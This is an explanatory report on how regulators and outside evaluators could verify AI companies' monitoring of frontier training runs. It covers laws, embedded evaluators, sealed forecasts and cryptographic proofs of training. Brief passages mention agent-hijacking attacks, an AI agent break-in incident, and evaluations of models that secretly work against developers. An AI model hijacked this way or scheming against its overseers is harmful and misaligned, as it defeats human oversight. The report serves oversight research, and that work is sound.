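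The training log also shows whether a run paused, but not why it paused or whether anyone investigated the surprising result before the run resumed. To find out, an outsider needs the original alert, the record of the decision, and a chance to question the staff who made that decision.

An outsider who has the forecast and the results can compare them without the company's help. OpenAI has never promised to make this comparison, but an outsider could if OpenAI wrote its forecast down.

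### Sharing information before a run

Belfield lists what companies could tell governments or the public before a frontier training run. They would give the expected start and end dates, the amount of compute, a description of the pre-training data, and the expected capability, including whether it will come near a risk threshold. They would explain how they will monitor the model during training and protect it from theft. They would also give the computing cluster's location, owner, power source and size, and say which teams will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks.

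The length of the run, the compute, the amount of data and the expected capability should be in proportion to one another, Belfield points out, so a figure that doesn't fit the others should prompt questions. Two rough formulas show how a regulator could check this:

$$C \approx n f u t, \qquad C \approx 6ND.$$

Here $C$ is training compute, $n$ is the number of chips, $f$ is the number of operations each chip can perform per second, $u$ is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice, and $t$ is the length of the run in seconds. $N$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens.

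Suppose a company declares a 90-day run on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40 per cent of full speed, the chips would perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. A model with a trillion active parameters would have to train on about 52 trillion tokens to use that much compute. If the company had declared only 15 trillion, pre-training would account for less than a third of the total. The rest might have an innocent explanation, such as a long RL stage, but the regulator could ask the company to account for it.

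The link from compute to capability is much less exact. A company could declare its chips, dates and data truthfully and still understate the capability it expects, because outsiders can't see how much its methods have improved. Cross-checking would therefore expose a company that hid most of a training run, but probably not one that understated its forecast by ten points.

One of the three objections Belfield considers is that sharing this information would burden companies. He replies that they should already have the information, and that writing it up would cost a small fraction of what the run costs.

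Another objection is that publishing details of a cluster or its security could help attackers. Belfield suggests giving the public a short statement, saying, for example, that security is good enough to meet the company's commitments, and giving the details only to the government. He also doubts that the locations of the largest clusters can stay secret for long, since their power plants are visible in satellite images.

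The third objection, commercial secrecy, is the most serious. Dates and compute reveal a company's costs and release plans, and a competitor could use them to bring forward its own release. Belfield says that companies could share sensitive figures only with governments, and that the harm to companies has to be weighed against the benefit to society, but he doesn't say which is greater.

Secrecy is less of an obstacle to monitoring than it looks. A regulator could keep the forecast confidential until after the model's release, when competitors can measure the model's capability themselves. The government might leak the forecast, but it already holds confidential information from other industries.

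President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the US government about the largest training runs, including their security measures and test results. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, his administration has since focused on winning the AI race with China, while states have continued to pass their own AI laws.

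### Laws and lawsuits

| Rule | What outsiders can get | How far it reaches training |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents, access to models, fines | Early notice of large runs, but most duties depend on the model reaching the EU market |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published safety framework, incident reports, fines | As far as the company's own framework does |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California |
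| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Probably only in retrospect |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Reports from outside auditors | As far as each company allows |

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents from a developer and evaluate its model, if necessary with access to the source code. It can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access or giving misleading answers. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. They usually know this before training ends because they plan compute in advance.

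The AI Office could ask for a forecast and checkpoint results during a training run. Companies that signed the Code of Practice have agreed to estimate when their models will reach the next risk tier, which would give the office a good starting point. But a company could dispute the office's authority over a model it trains only for its own researchers and never offers in Europe.

California's SB 53 instead requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that covers internal use as well as release, and to follow it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, roughly the smallest that the law treats as large.

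Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to testing every two weeks can break the law by testing a day late, while OpenAI could hardly break its statement that it "may from time to time" run lighter tests. The state could remove this incentive by setting a minimum testing schedule. SB 53 is more useful for checking what companies report, because it also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a company is following its framework.

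Illinois's audits could reveal tests that a company skipped, but not in time to affect the run. If staff skip a test in January 2028, an audit of that year in March 2029 would reveal the omission fourteen months later, when the company may have released several newer models. To catch a problem during training, the auditor would have to visit during the run or receive the logs as staff create them.

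Audits also need qualified auditors. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, announced OpenAI's support for two California bills that had passed the legislature and were on their way to the governor. SB 813 would set up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence, but neither bill would by itself require a developer to hire an auditor.

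Congress has not yet passed an equivalent law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in 2026. They introduced its rules for frontier models as a separate bill in July.

The only federal arrangement is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed in September. They agreed to let outside auditors assess their safety controls. No court can enforce the accord, and the companies decide what the auditors see.

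A government can also act on training without a law about AI. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards. The state is suing under California's public nuisance and unfair competition laws, so it doesn't have to show that OpenAI released a dangerous product. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct.

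The case also shows that this route produces evidence slowly. Bonta's office opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the complaint's allegation that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major lab has found, and that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. No court has tested the allegations. A subpoena could in principle obtain a forecast and the results of every checkpoint test, but here it came two months after the harm.

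### The government testing institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have the technical skill that most regulators lack. They test models under voluntary agreements, so a company can decide what to give them and when.

Assessors outside the company sometimes receive unfinished models. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model and the versions it was considering for release. It also gave both institutes early access. The British institute later tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. Neither example shows that testing happened while training could still be stopped, but both show that companies can share a checkpoint with outsiders without giving away the model.

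The institutes also find problems that companies miss. In 2025, CAISI discovered two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The flaws looked useless to an attacker at first, but OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents to create an attack that worked about half the time.

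A government institute could check a company's monitoring with fairly little work if the company gave it a sealed forecast before the run and a checkpoint halfway through. The institute could run the agreed tests on the checkpoint, then open the forecast and compare it with the results. It is better placed than a private auditor to keep secrets, and the companies don't pay it. But it depends on them for access, and if the agreement is voluntary, a company that disliked the result could decline to take part next time.

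### Evaluators inside the companies

An *embedded evaluator* works inside an AI company but for another organisation. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators and giving them access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. An evaluator with that much access could settle all four claims. The two companies have since put the idea into practice very differently.

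Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, and that METR can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

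Anthropic has set up three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the lowest level, groups such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. METR is so far the only evaluator at the top level.

METR published its criticism of Anthropic's August risk report within three weeks. It has also seen some of Anthropic's forecasts, so it is the outsider best placed to compare a forecast with a training run, but nobody has published such a comparison.

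OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces the terms.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Access to training |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected training checkpoints, data and records of interventions |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers | Analysis of training runs |
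| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far | Relevant checkpoints, attempts at tasks and monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Test results and safety-case documents |

This lets outsiders see into training. METR can sample checkpoints from a frontier RL run, which is much of the access it would need to check capability monitoring. But all four assessments concern how models behave or how well OpenAI can detect bad behaviour. None compares a model's capability with a forecast, and thezvi points out that none checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

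Assessors also have much less access than employees. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

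The rules on what Apollo can publish are more balanced. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. This restriction would still make it hard to check a company's response to a jump, because the best evidence of why a run continued may be what staff remember.

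### Independence and whistleblowers

Access is of limited use if the evaluator has reasons to please the company. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. This rule is sensible because even an honest evaluator might hesitate over a report that could lose its employer a much larger contract.

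Goodfire's independence is open to question for a different reason. thezvi relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work. Such work may well improve safety, but the public has less reason to treat it as an independent check.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison omits that bank inspectors work for the state and have legal powers, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. METR's right to publish protects its findings for now, but there is no public evidence that it could stay if Anthropic wanted it to leave.

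Employees are another source of evidence. An engineer on the training team would notice if nobody had run the test, while an evaluator would have to know which log to ask for. SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and large developers must provide an anonymous way to report such concerns internally. That protection may not cover an employee who reports only that a checkpoint exceeded its forecast, unless the company had committed in its framework to respond to such a result.

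In 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's review of the Hugging Face incident. The stated reason was apparently that they had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. thezvi says the dismissals, justified or not, could discourage other employees from talking to assessors. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote that before leaving he had asked colleagues why OpenAI was negotiating with outside auditors over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and that nobody had a good answer.

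### Amodei's legislative proposals

On 30 November, Amodei proposed turning several of these voluntary practices into law. He set out five principles, most of which would reach training as well as release:

- Companies would assess safety, alignment and security risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*.
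- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and the authorities could block the release of an unsafe one.
- Companies would have to give independent embedded evaluators employee-like access.
- A significantly more capable model could not help to improve future models for 60 to 90 days.
- Companies would need to meet higher safety standards as their models became more capable. If capability passed certain limits without matching safeguards, the authorities could stop a model's training or use, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

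The power to stop training goes beyond what Anthropic asked for earlier in the year. In June, the company called on Congress to require independent testing and let the government block or delay dangerous deployments, Quartz (2026) reported. The plan applied to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in research spending. As reported, the government could block a model only when a company wanted to deploy it.

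Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei calls the waiting period a "control rod" for AI research that improves itself. The wait would also give outsiders more time to compare the finished model with its forecast. An assessment as long as Transluce's six-week pilot would fit within 60 days, but one as long as Apollo's would take more than 90. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is long enough to repeat automated tests, but probably too short for a thorough outside review.

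If Congress adopted the proposals, regulators would have most of the access they need to check companies' monitoring. But the principles, as reported, don't require companies to write down a range of expected scores, so regulators might have nothing to compare the results with.

Some critics want much stricter rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Others fear that strict rules would help established companies dominate the industry. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they followed the rules. These remain proposals, since the new Congress doesn't convene until January 2027.

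### The record so far

Little public evidence shows whether companies keep their testing promises. Anthropic published some of the most specific evidence in October 2024, in its first review of how well it had followed its own policy. The company had completed one set of evaluations three days late and had been unclear about how to record changes to its tests. In some tests it had not used standard techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning, that might have raised the scores slightly. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe.

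The late tests matter less than the weak elicitation. Outsiders could hardly have found either problem without access to Anthropic's records. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, but it could only report lapses it had noticed. Other companies haven't made similar admissions, but that isn't evidence that they did better.

The terms of METR's access have varied widely between reviews. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post, which was published in June. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, the model's raw written reasoning and a version without guardrails, but METR lists no checkpoints from earlier in training. A review on those terms can provide some information about the finished model, but it can't establish whether OpenAI tested the model on time or had predicted the result.

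The investigation of the Hugging Face incident went deeper, but time was short. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers had two days at OpenAI at first, and six in total after further visits. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. Auditing a training run could involve even more records. An auditor with a dated forecast and a list of planned tests would know which records to read first, which is another reason to settle both before the run.

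The best systematic comparison of companies covers their promises rather than their conduct. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores, so readers can check them. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8. A company that adopted the industry's best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

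The study classes continuous monitoring, including comparison with thresholds set in advance, as risk treatment. The median score in that category was 21 per cent, and a company that matched the best score on each criterion would reach 54 per cent. The study puts setting risk limits and turning them into measurable thresholds under risk analysis and evaluation, where the median was 17 per cent and a company that matched the best scores would reach only 39 per cent. These scores are only a rough guide to monitoring, because the categories cover many other practices and the thresholds are not forecasts.

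The study also found few internal checks. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and the lack of change logs made it hard for outsiders to tell whether a revision was reasonable.

SaferAI acknowledges that a written commitment may not match what a company does. A developer could score badly because its framework didn't mention that it tests every checkpoint against a careful forecast, or score well by promising those tests and then skip them when a release was running late. SaferAI also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so even a high score would be a weak reason to trust a company whose training logs nobody else had read.

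## Technical proof of what happened in a training run

An auditor can check a company's monitoring by reading its records, but only if the company opens them and trusts the auditor with its secrets. Technical methods could give outsiders evidence without that access or trust. A company could already seal a forecast, but researchers have proved training histories only for fairly small models, and purely cryptographic proofs of training are still far too slow for large ones.

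### Sealed forecasts

A developer can prove that it wrote a forecast by a certain date without revealing the forecast until later. It does this with a cryptographic hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

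Suppose a developer writes, "Halfway checkpoint, hacking test version 3, one attempt per task: 40 to 50 per cent." It hashes this line and publishes the hash on 1 March, before the run. In June it publishes the line itself, and anyone can hash it and compare the two hashes. If the developer had changed 50 to 60 in the meantime, the hashes wouldn't match.

With this version, outsiders could work out the forecast early, because only 5,050 ranges have whole-number ends between 0 and 100, and a computer can hash them all in a moment. The developer should add a long random string to the line before hashing it, and reveal that string in June too. With 128 random bits, an outsider would have to try about 3 × 10³⁸ strings for each range. Competitors then learn nothing from the seal, which removes much of the commercial objection to forecasting in public.

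Sealing doesn't stop a developer from filing several forecasts and revealing only the one that turned out right, because that one would still have a matching hash and a genuine date. To prevent this, a public register would have to count the filings for each run and mark as wrong any that the developer hasn't opened by a deadline. A developer that filed ten ranges to cover every possible score would then have a record of one success in ten.

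*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher et al., 2026) describes a similar register for scientific research. A scientist posts a plan before each training run they want verified, and the register keeps every plan with its verdict, including the rejected ones. But the scientist can experiment freely before posting, and SciCheck doesn't check how they arrived at the plan. A developer with the same freedom could secretly train a model to the halfway point, test it, and then file a "forecast" for the official run. A seal proves that a text existed on a certain date, so an outsider also needs evidence of when training began and how many runs there were.

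A seal can't show that the developer made the forecast in good faith. A company that privately expects 45 per cent could seal a range of 60 to 80, so that hardly any result would count as a surprise. A long record of forecasts and results would help expose this. If the middle of each range is an honest best guess, about half the results should land above it, and ten independent results would all land below it only once in 1,024 times. But forecasts for the same run tend to be wrong in the same direction, so the record would have to cover many runs.

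### Re-running parts of the training

To check when a run began and what it produced, an outsider can use a *training transcript*, a record of the data in order, the settings and the saved checkpoints. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a system for checking such transcripts against evidence from the chips. Each chip in a large run holds part of the model's parameters. At random moments, its built-in software would pause briefly, hash those parameters and store the hash where the company can't change it. The timing is random because the company could otherwise swap in harmless parameters just before each hash. An inspector would later read the hashes from a random sample of chips, and the company would have to produce a transcript that accounts for each one.

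A company could invent a transcript, so the inspector has to test it. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, and tiny rounding differences between chips would lead to a different final model anyway. Over a short stretch, though, the differences stay small. The inspector starts from one checkpoint, $W_{i-1}$, trains on the recorded data, and compares the result, $\hat W_i$, with the checkpoint that the company recorded next, $W_i$:

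$$\text{error} = \frac{\lVert \hat W_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert\right)}.$$

The error is the distance between the two results divided by the average distance that the parameters moved. It is close to zero when the segment was reported honestly.

If a share $s$ of the segments is fake and the inspector re-runs $k$ of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

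$$1-(1-s)^k.$$

The K2 team usually kept a checkpoint every 5,000 steps, which divides its pre-training into 90 segments. An inspector would have to re-run 22 of them, or about a quarter of the pre-training, to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a company that faked a tenth of the segments. With a checkpoint every 250 steps, there would be 1,800 segments, and re-running 22 would take 1.2 per cent of the computing used for pre-training. But the company would have to store 1,800 checkpoints, and each can take up terabytes.

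Nguyen and colleagues reduce the storage by having the trainer commit to the checkpoints in batches. The trainer combines the hashes of each batch into a single hash and publishes it. A random draw then decides which segments the verifier will check, and the trainer deletes the rest. This cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in their tests. *OVIG* (2026) also fixes the training states by hash before the draw, so that a trainer can't alter a segment after learning that it will be checked. The draw has to stay unpredictable until the end, because a trainer that knew there would be only 22 checks and had already seen all 22 could safely fake the remaining segments.

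### Traces of the training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed a cheaper test that can cover every segment. Just after a model trains on a piece of text, it predicts that text slightly better than similar text it has never seen. The advantage then fades. For a piece of training text $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, they measured

$$M(d,W) = \text{average loss on unseen text} - \text{loss on } d.$$

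If the transcript is accurate, $M$ should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on $d$. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and in models with up to a billion. Sampling 1 per cent of the training text was enough. They estimate that the new tests add about 1.3 per cent to the run's computing, not counting any re-running of suspicious segments.

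| How a company might cheat | What could expose it |
|---|---|
| Join the start of one run to the end of another | The parameters jump at the join, and later checkpoints show no trace of the earlier data |
| Invent checkpoints to smooth over that jump | The invented checkpoints show no trace of the data that supposedly produced them |
| Train on less data than it declared | Too many of the declared examples left no trace |
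| Train on extra data that it didn't declare | The parameters change unusually much, or a re-run segment ends in a different place |

These tests are weakest on the last row, which matters most for dangerous capabilities. An inspector can't look for traces of text that the company never disclosed. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their defences would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. That could be enough data for a set of hacking exercises.

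They also had to stop companies from inventing a second, innocent transcript that leads to the same final model. Their solution is to calculate the random seed, which fixes the model's initial parameters and the order of the data, from the data itself:

$$\text{seed} = H\big(H(d_1)\circ H(d_2)\circ\dots\circ H(d_n)\circ r\big).$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $\circ$ means joining strings, and $r$ is a short number that the developer chooses. Changing a single character of the data changes the seed and so the whole order of training. The developer therefore can't choose data to fit a model it already has.

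A developer could use the same method to tie a sealed forecast to a run. If it included the forecast's hash in the seed, the initial parameters would depend on the forecast, so each run would have exactly one forecast, written before training began. To replace the forecast after seeing the results, the developer would have to train the model again. It could still do several runs and declare only the one that matched its forecast.

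These proofs are hard to extend to reinforcement learning (RL), because the model produces much of its own training data as it goes and the developer can't fix the data in advance. Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply to RL. An inspector could still re-run an RL update from recorded attempts, but that would not prove the developer recorded every attempt. The best-developed proofs therefore cover pre-training, while much of the recent gain in capability has come from later stages.

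A verified transcript helps with monitoring because it shows which checkpoints the run produced, although it doesn't measure their capability. This would prevent a company from giving testers a weaker model and claiming that it was the halfway checkpoint, or from leaving out a checkpoint that did alarmingly well.

### Progress since 2023

Shavit's system would need new software on the chips, which nobody has yet deployed for this purpose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this kind of logging as moderately feasible and one to five years away.

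*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that uses only software. At every training update, the system records short fingerprints of the parameters, the data and the optimiser's state, and links these records in a chain so that nobody can remove or alter one without breaking the links. It also replays a random 1 per cent of the updates while training continues. A verifier can later check the records with little computation, without repeating the run.

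Replaying 1 per cent of updates would catch a single false update only 1 per cent of the time, but if 300 updates were false, it would catch at least one 95 per cent of the time. In a run as long as K2's pre-training, 300 updates are less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the total. The fingerprints provide further protection. In Liu and Sharma's experiments, the system almost always detected added, missing or substituted data in amounts likely to affect the model much.

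Liu and Sharma tested their method on models with up to 2.02 billion parameters, where training took up to 19 per cent longer and used up to 11 per cent more memory. At the highest rate, a 90-day run would take 17 days longer. Shavit warned in 2023 that developers would accept an overhead of 1 per cent much more easily than one of 20 per cent, so this overhead may still be too high for a company in a close race. The largest K2 model also has about 185 times as many parameters as the largest model they tested, and they used only one or two processors at a time. Nobody knows how the overhead would change across tens of thousands of processors.

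The system also depends on a program that runs on the trainer's own machines. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the trainer can't copy its behaviour or modify it undetected. That seems reasonable for a public leaderboard of academic models, one of their intended uses. It is a much bolder assumption for a company that has billions of dollars at stake and AI models that are good at reverse-engineering software.

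SciCheck is much further from use on large models. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on networks with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. Checking a run took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as repeating it, mainly because the verifier trains a separate model for comparison. Their most useful result for frontier training is that they could not distinguish a fake run from an honest one using the statistics the trainer recorded at each step when the fake replayed genuine statistics. They could detect the fake only by re-running segments of the training. A company that shares its training graphs but no checkpoints would therefore give outsiders weak evidence.

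### Tests on hardware both sides trust

Re-running a segment or testing a checkpoint requires loading the model, which companies don't want outsiders to have. Shavit proposes a *trusted cluster*, a small data centre that has no connection to the outside world and that both the company and the inspector have examined. The company first gives the inspector hashes of its transcript, then loads the real files inside the cluster. Software there confirms that the files match the hashes, re-runs the chosen segments, gives the model an agreed set of tests and shows the inspector only the results.

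*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that re-running parts of a training run in such a cluster could verify practically every property of the run. But the cluster needs hardware that can reproduce the company's training closely enough, and Shavit expects keeping such hardware to be quite hard as companies change their chips.

A secure chip could do the same job on a smaller scale. The chip encrypts its memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it. It also signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program it ran. The company would load its encrypted model, and the auditor would load encrypted test questions. The chip would run the test and sign the score together with hashes of the model, the questions and the program. The auditor would never see the model, and the company could not train its next model on the questions.

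The chip is the weak point because a company has unlimited physical access to its own chips, and Shavit notes that someone with such access can generally defeat these protections. Most such attacks visibly damage the chip, so inspectors could look for damage or seal the chips in tamper-evident packaging. They could also run the test on a machine that the company never handles.

Secrecy also makes it harder to test a model thoroughly. Good testers read a model's failed attempts, change the prompts and tools, and try again. If the chip releases only a score on 200 tasks, it reveals less than 8 bits of information, which is far too little to leak a model but gives the tester almost nothing to learn from. Releasing the full text of every attempt would help the tester do a better job, but it would also give the company more reason to worry about what gets out. One compromise is to let testers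 work freely inside the trusted cluster and to inspect whatever they take out.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing why. A company could prove that it has a model with a particular hash, and that the model scores 58 per cent on a particular test, without showing anyone the model. An outsider could check the proof on an ordinary computer without trusting any of the company's hardware.

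These methods are slow because the company has to prove the arithmetic as well as do it. Liu and Sharma consider them usually too slow for proving a training run, and cite one that handles an update to a model of 10 million parameters in just under a second. If that update took a full second and the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, each update of the largest K2 model would take about ten hours, and all 450,000 would take more than 500 years on the same equipment. A company could shorten this by doing much of the work in parallel, but K2's updates also covered far more text than a small experiment's would, which would lengthen it. Liu and Sharma also cite a more optimistic 2026 preprint by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, entitled *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

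Proving a test result is easier, because the model only has to read and answer. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter per token. A model with a trillion active parameters would therefore need 2 × 10¹⁸ operations to process a million tokens, which would take about 80 minutes on a chip that manages 40 per cent of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Suppose, for illustration, that proving the calculation takes 10,000 times as long as doing it. A thousand chips could then prove the result in about 14 hours. But if the model processes a million tokens on each of 200 hacking tasks, the same chips would need almost four months to prove all the results.

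In hacking tests, the model sends commands to a simulated network and receives replies, so the proof would also have to cover the network's behaviour. This method is much better suited to tests in which the model only reads a fixed text.

The model's hash also needs a link to the training run. Otherwise, a company could prove a genuine score for last year's model and present it as this year's. Attestations from secure chips have the same problem. A training transcript could solve it by showing that the model with this hash is the checkpoint from step 225,000 of the declared run.

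### Counting chips

A transcript proves what happened in a declared run. To find out whether there were undeclared runs, an inspector has to account for the company's chips. In Shavit's system, governments would keep a register of who owns each AI chip, starting at the factories, and inspectors would check a random sample of the chips. If a chip held a hash that did not match any declared run, the company would have to explain it.

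The sample can be surprisingly small. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and uses 4 per cent of them for a secret run. If each chip stores a hash every ten days on average, it has about a 95 per cent chance of storing at least one in a month. A randomly chosen chip then has a 3.8 per cent chance of holding evidence of the run. With 60 inspections, the chance of finding some is

$$1-(1-0.038)^{60} \approx 0.90.$$

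Shavit calculated that about 60 inspections a year would be enough to catch a company of this size doing a run well above 10²⁶ operations. Catching a run the size of GPT-3's, roughly 400 times smaller, would take about 24,000. He also estimated that detecting runs of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. He assumed there were 10 million chips worldwide. With more chips in use, the inspectors would have to check more of them.

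This method has gaps too. Companies already own many older chips that may lack the necessary security features. Chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and nobody can reliably tell from the chip alone whether it was training an AI model, so Shavit would exempt some chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also considers devices that record traffic on a data centre's network, which would not depend on the chips' own software.

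Counting a company's chips makes it harder for the company to train several models and show outsiders only the one that matched its forecast. Even a perfect count would not show how capable a model is, because some companies' methods are more efficient than others'.

### Checking OpenAI's perplexity figures

InfoCom reported that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures, which makes them a good case for these methods. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI kept out of training. OpenAI has a reason to want better evidence across the industry. It complained in November that it makes safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

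| What an outsider would want to know | What would help | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI used the same text for every model | A published hash of the text | Whether earlier measurements used it |
| The loss is correct | A test on a secure chip, or a zero-knowledge proof | Whether the tested model is the one OpenAI named |
| The model came from the declared run | A verified training transcript | Older runs that lack the necessary records |
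| The text was not in the training data | A search of the recorded data | Near-copies of the text |
| OpenAI has no undeclared model with a lower loss | A count of its chips | How capable any undeclared model is |

Perplexity suits these methods unusually well because the model reads a fixed text once, with no tools, special prompts or opportunity to refuse. A secure chip could measure it with little computation, and it is probably the first result from a large model for which a zero-knowledge proof would be practical. OpenAI could publish hashes of the text and its base models now, so that outsiders could detect any later change to either.

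Programmers constantly revise a company's code and copy parts of it from file to file. The training data could therefore contain near-copies of the snapshot, such as a later version of the same file, that an exact search would not find. To check for them, an auditor inside a trusted cluster could compare the model's loss on the snapshot with its loss on code that the company wrote after the training data was complete. If the loss was much lower on the snapshot, the model had probably been trained on something similar.

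Microsoft has measured one of its own models on the text, so it could confirm that the text exists and gives sensible results. But it has not published a check of OpenAI's models.

A proof of the arithmetic would not settle every dispute about the figures. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that it may not have corrected for this. He also reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, suspects that the shape of the published curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the amount of test text is small. Outsiders would need to read the measuring program and try it on other text to resolve these questions.

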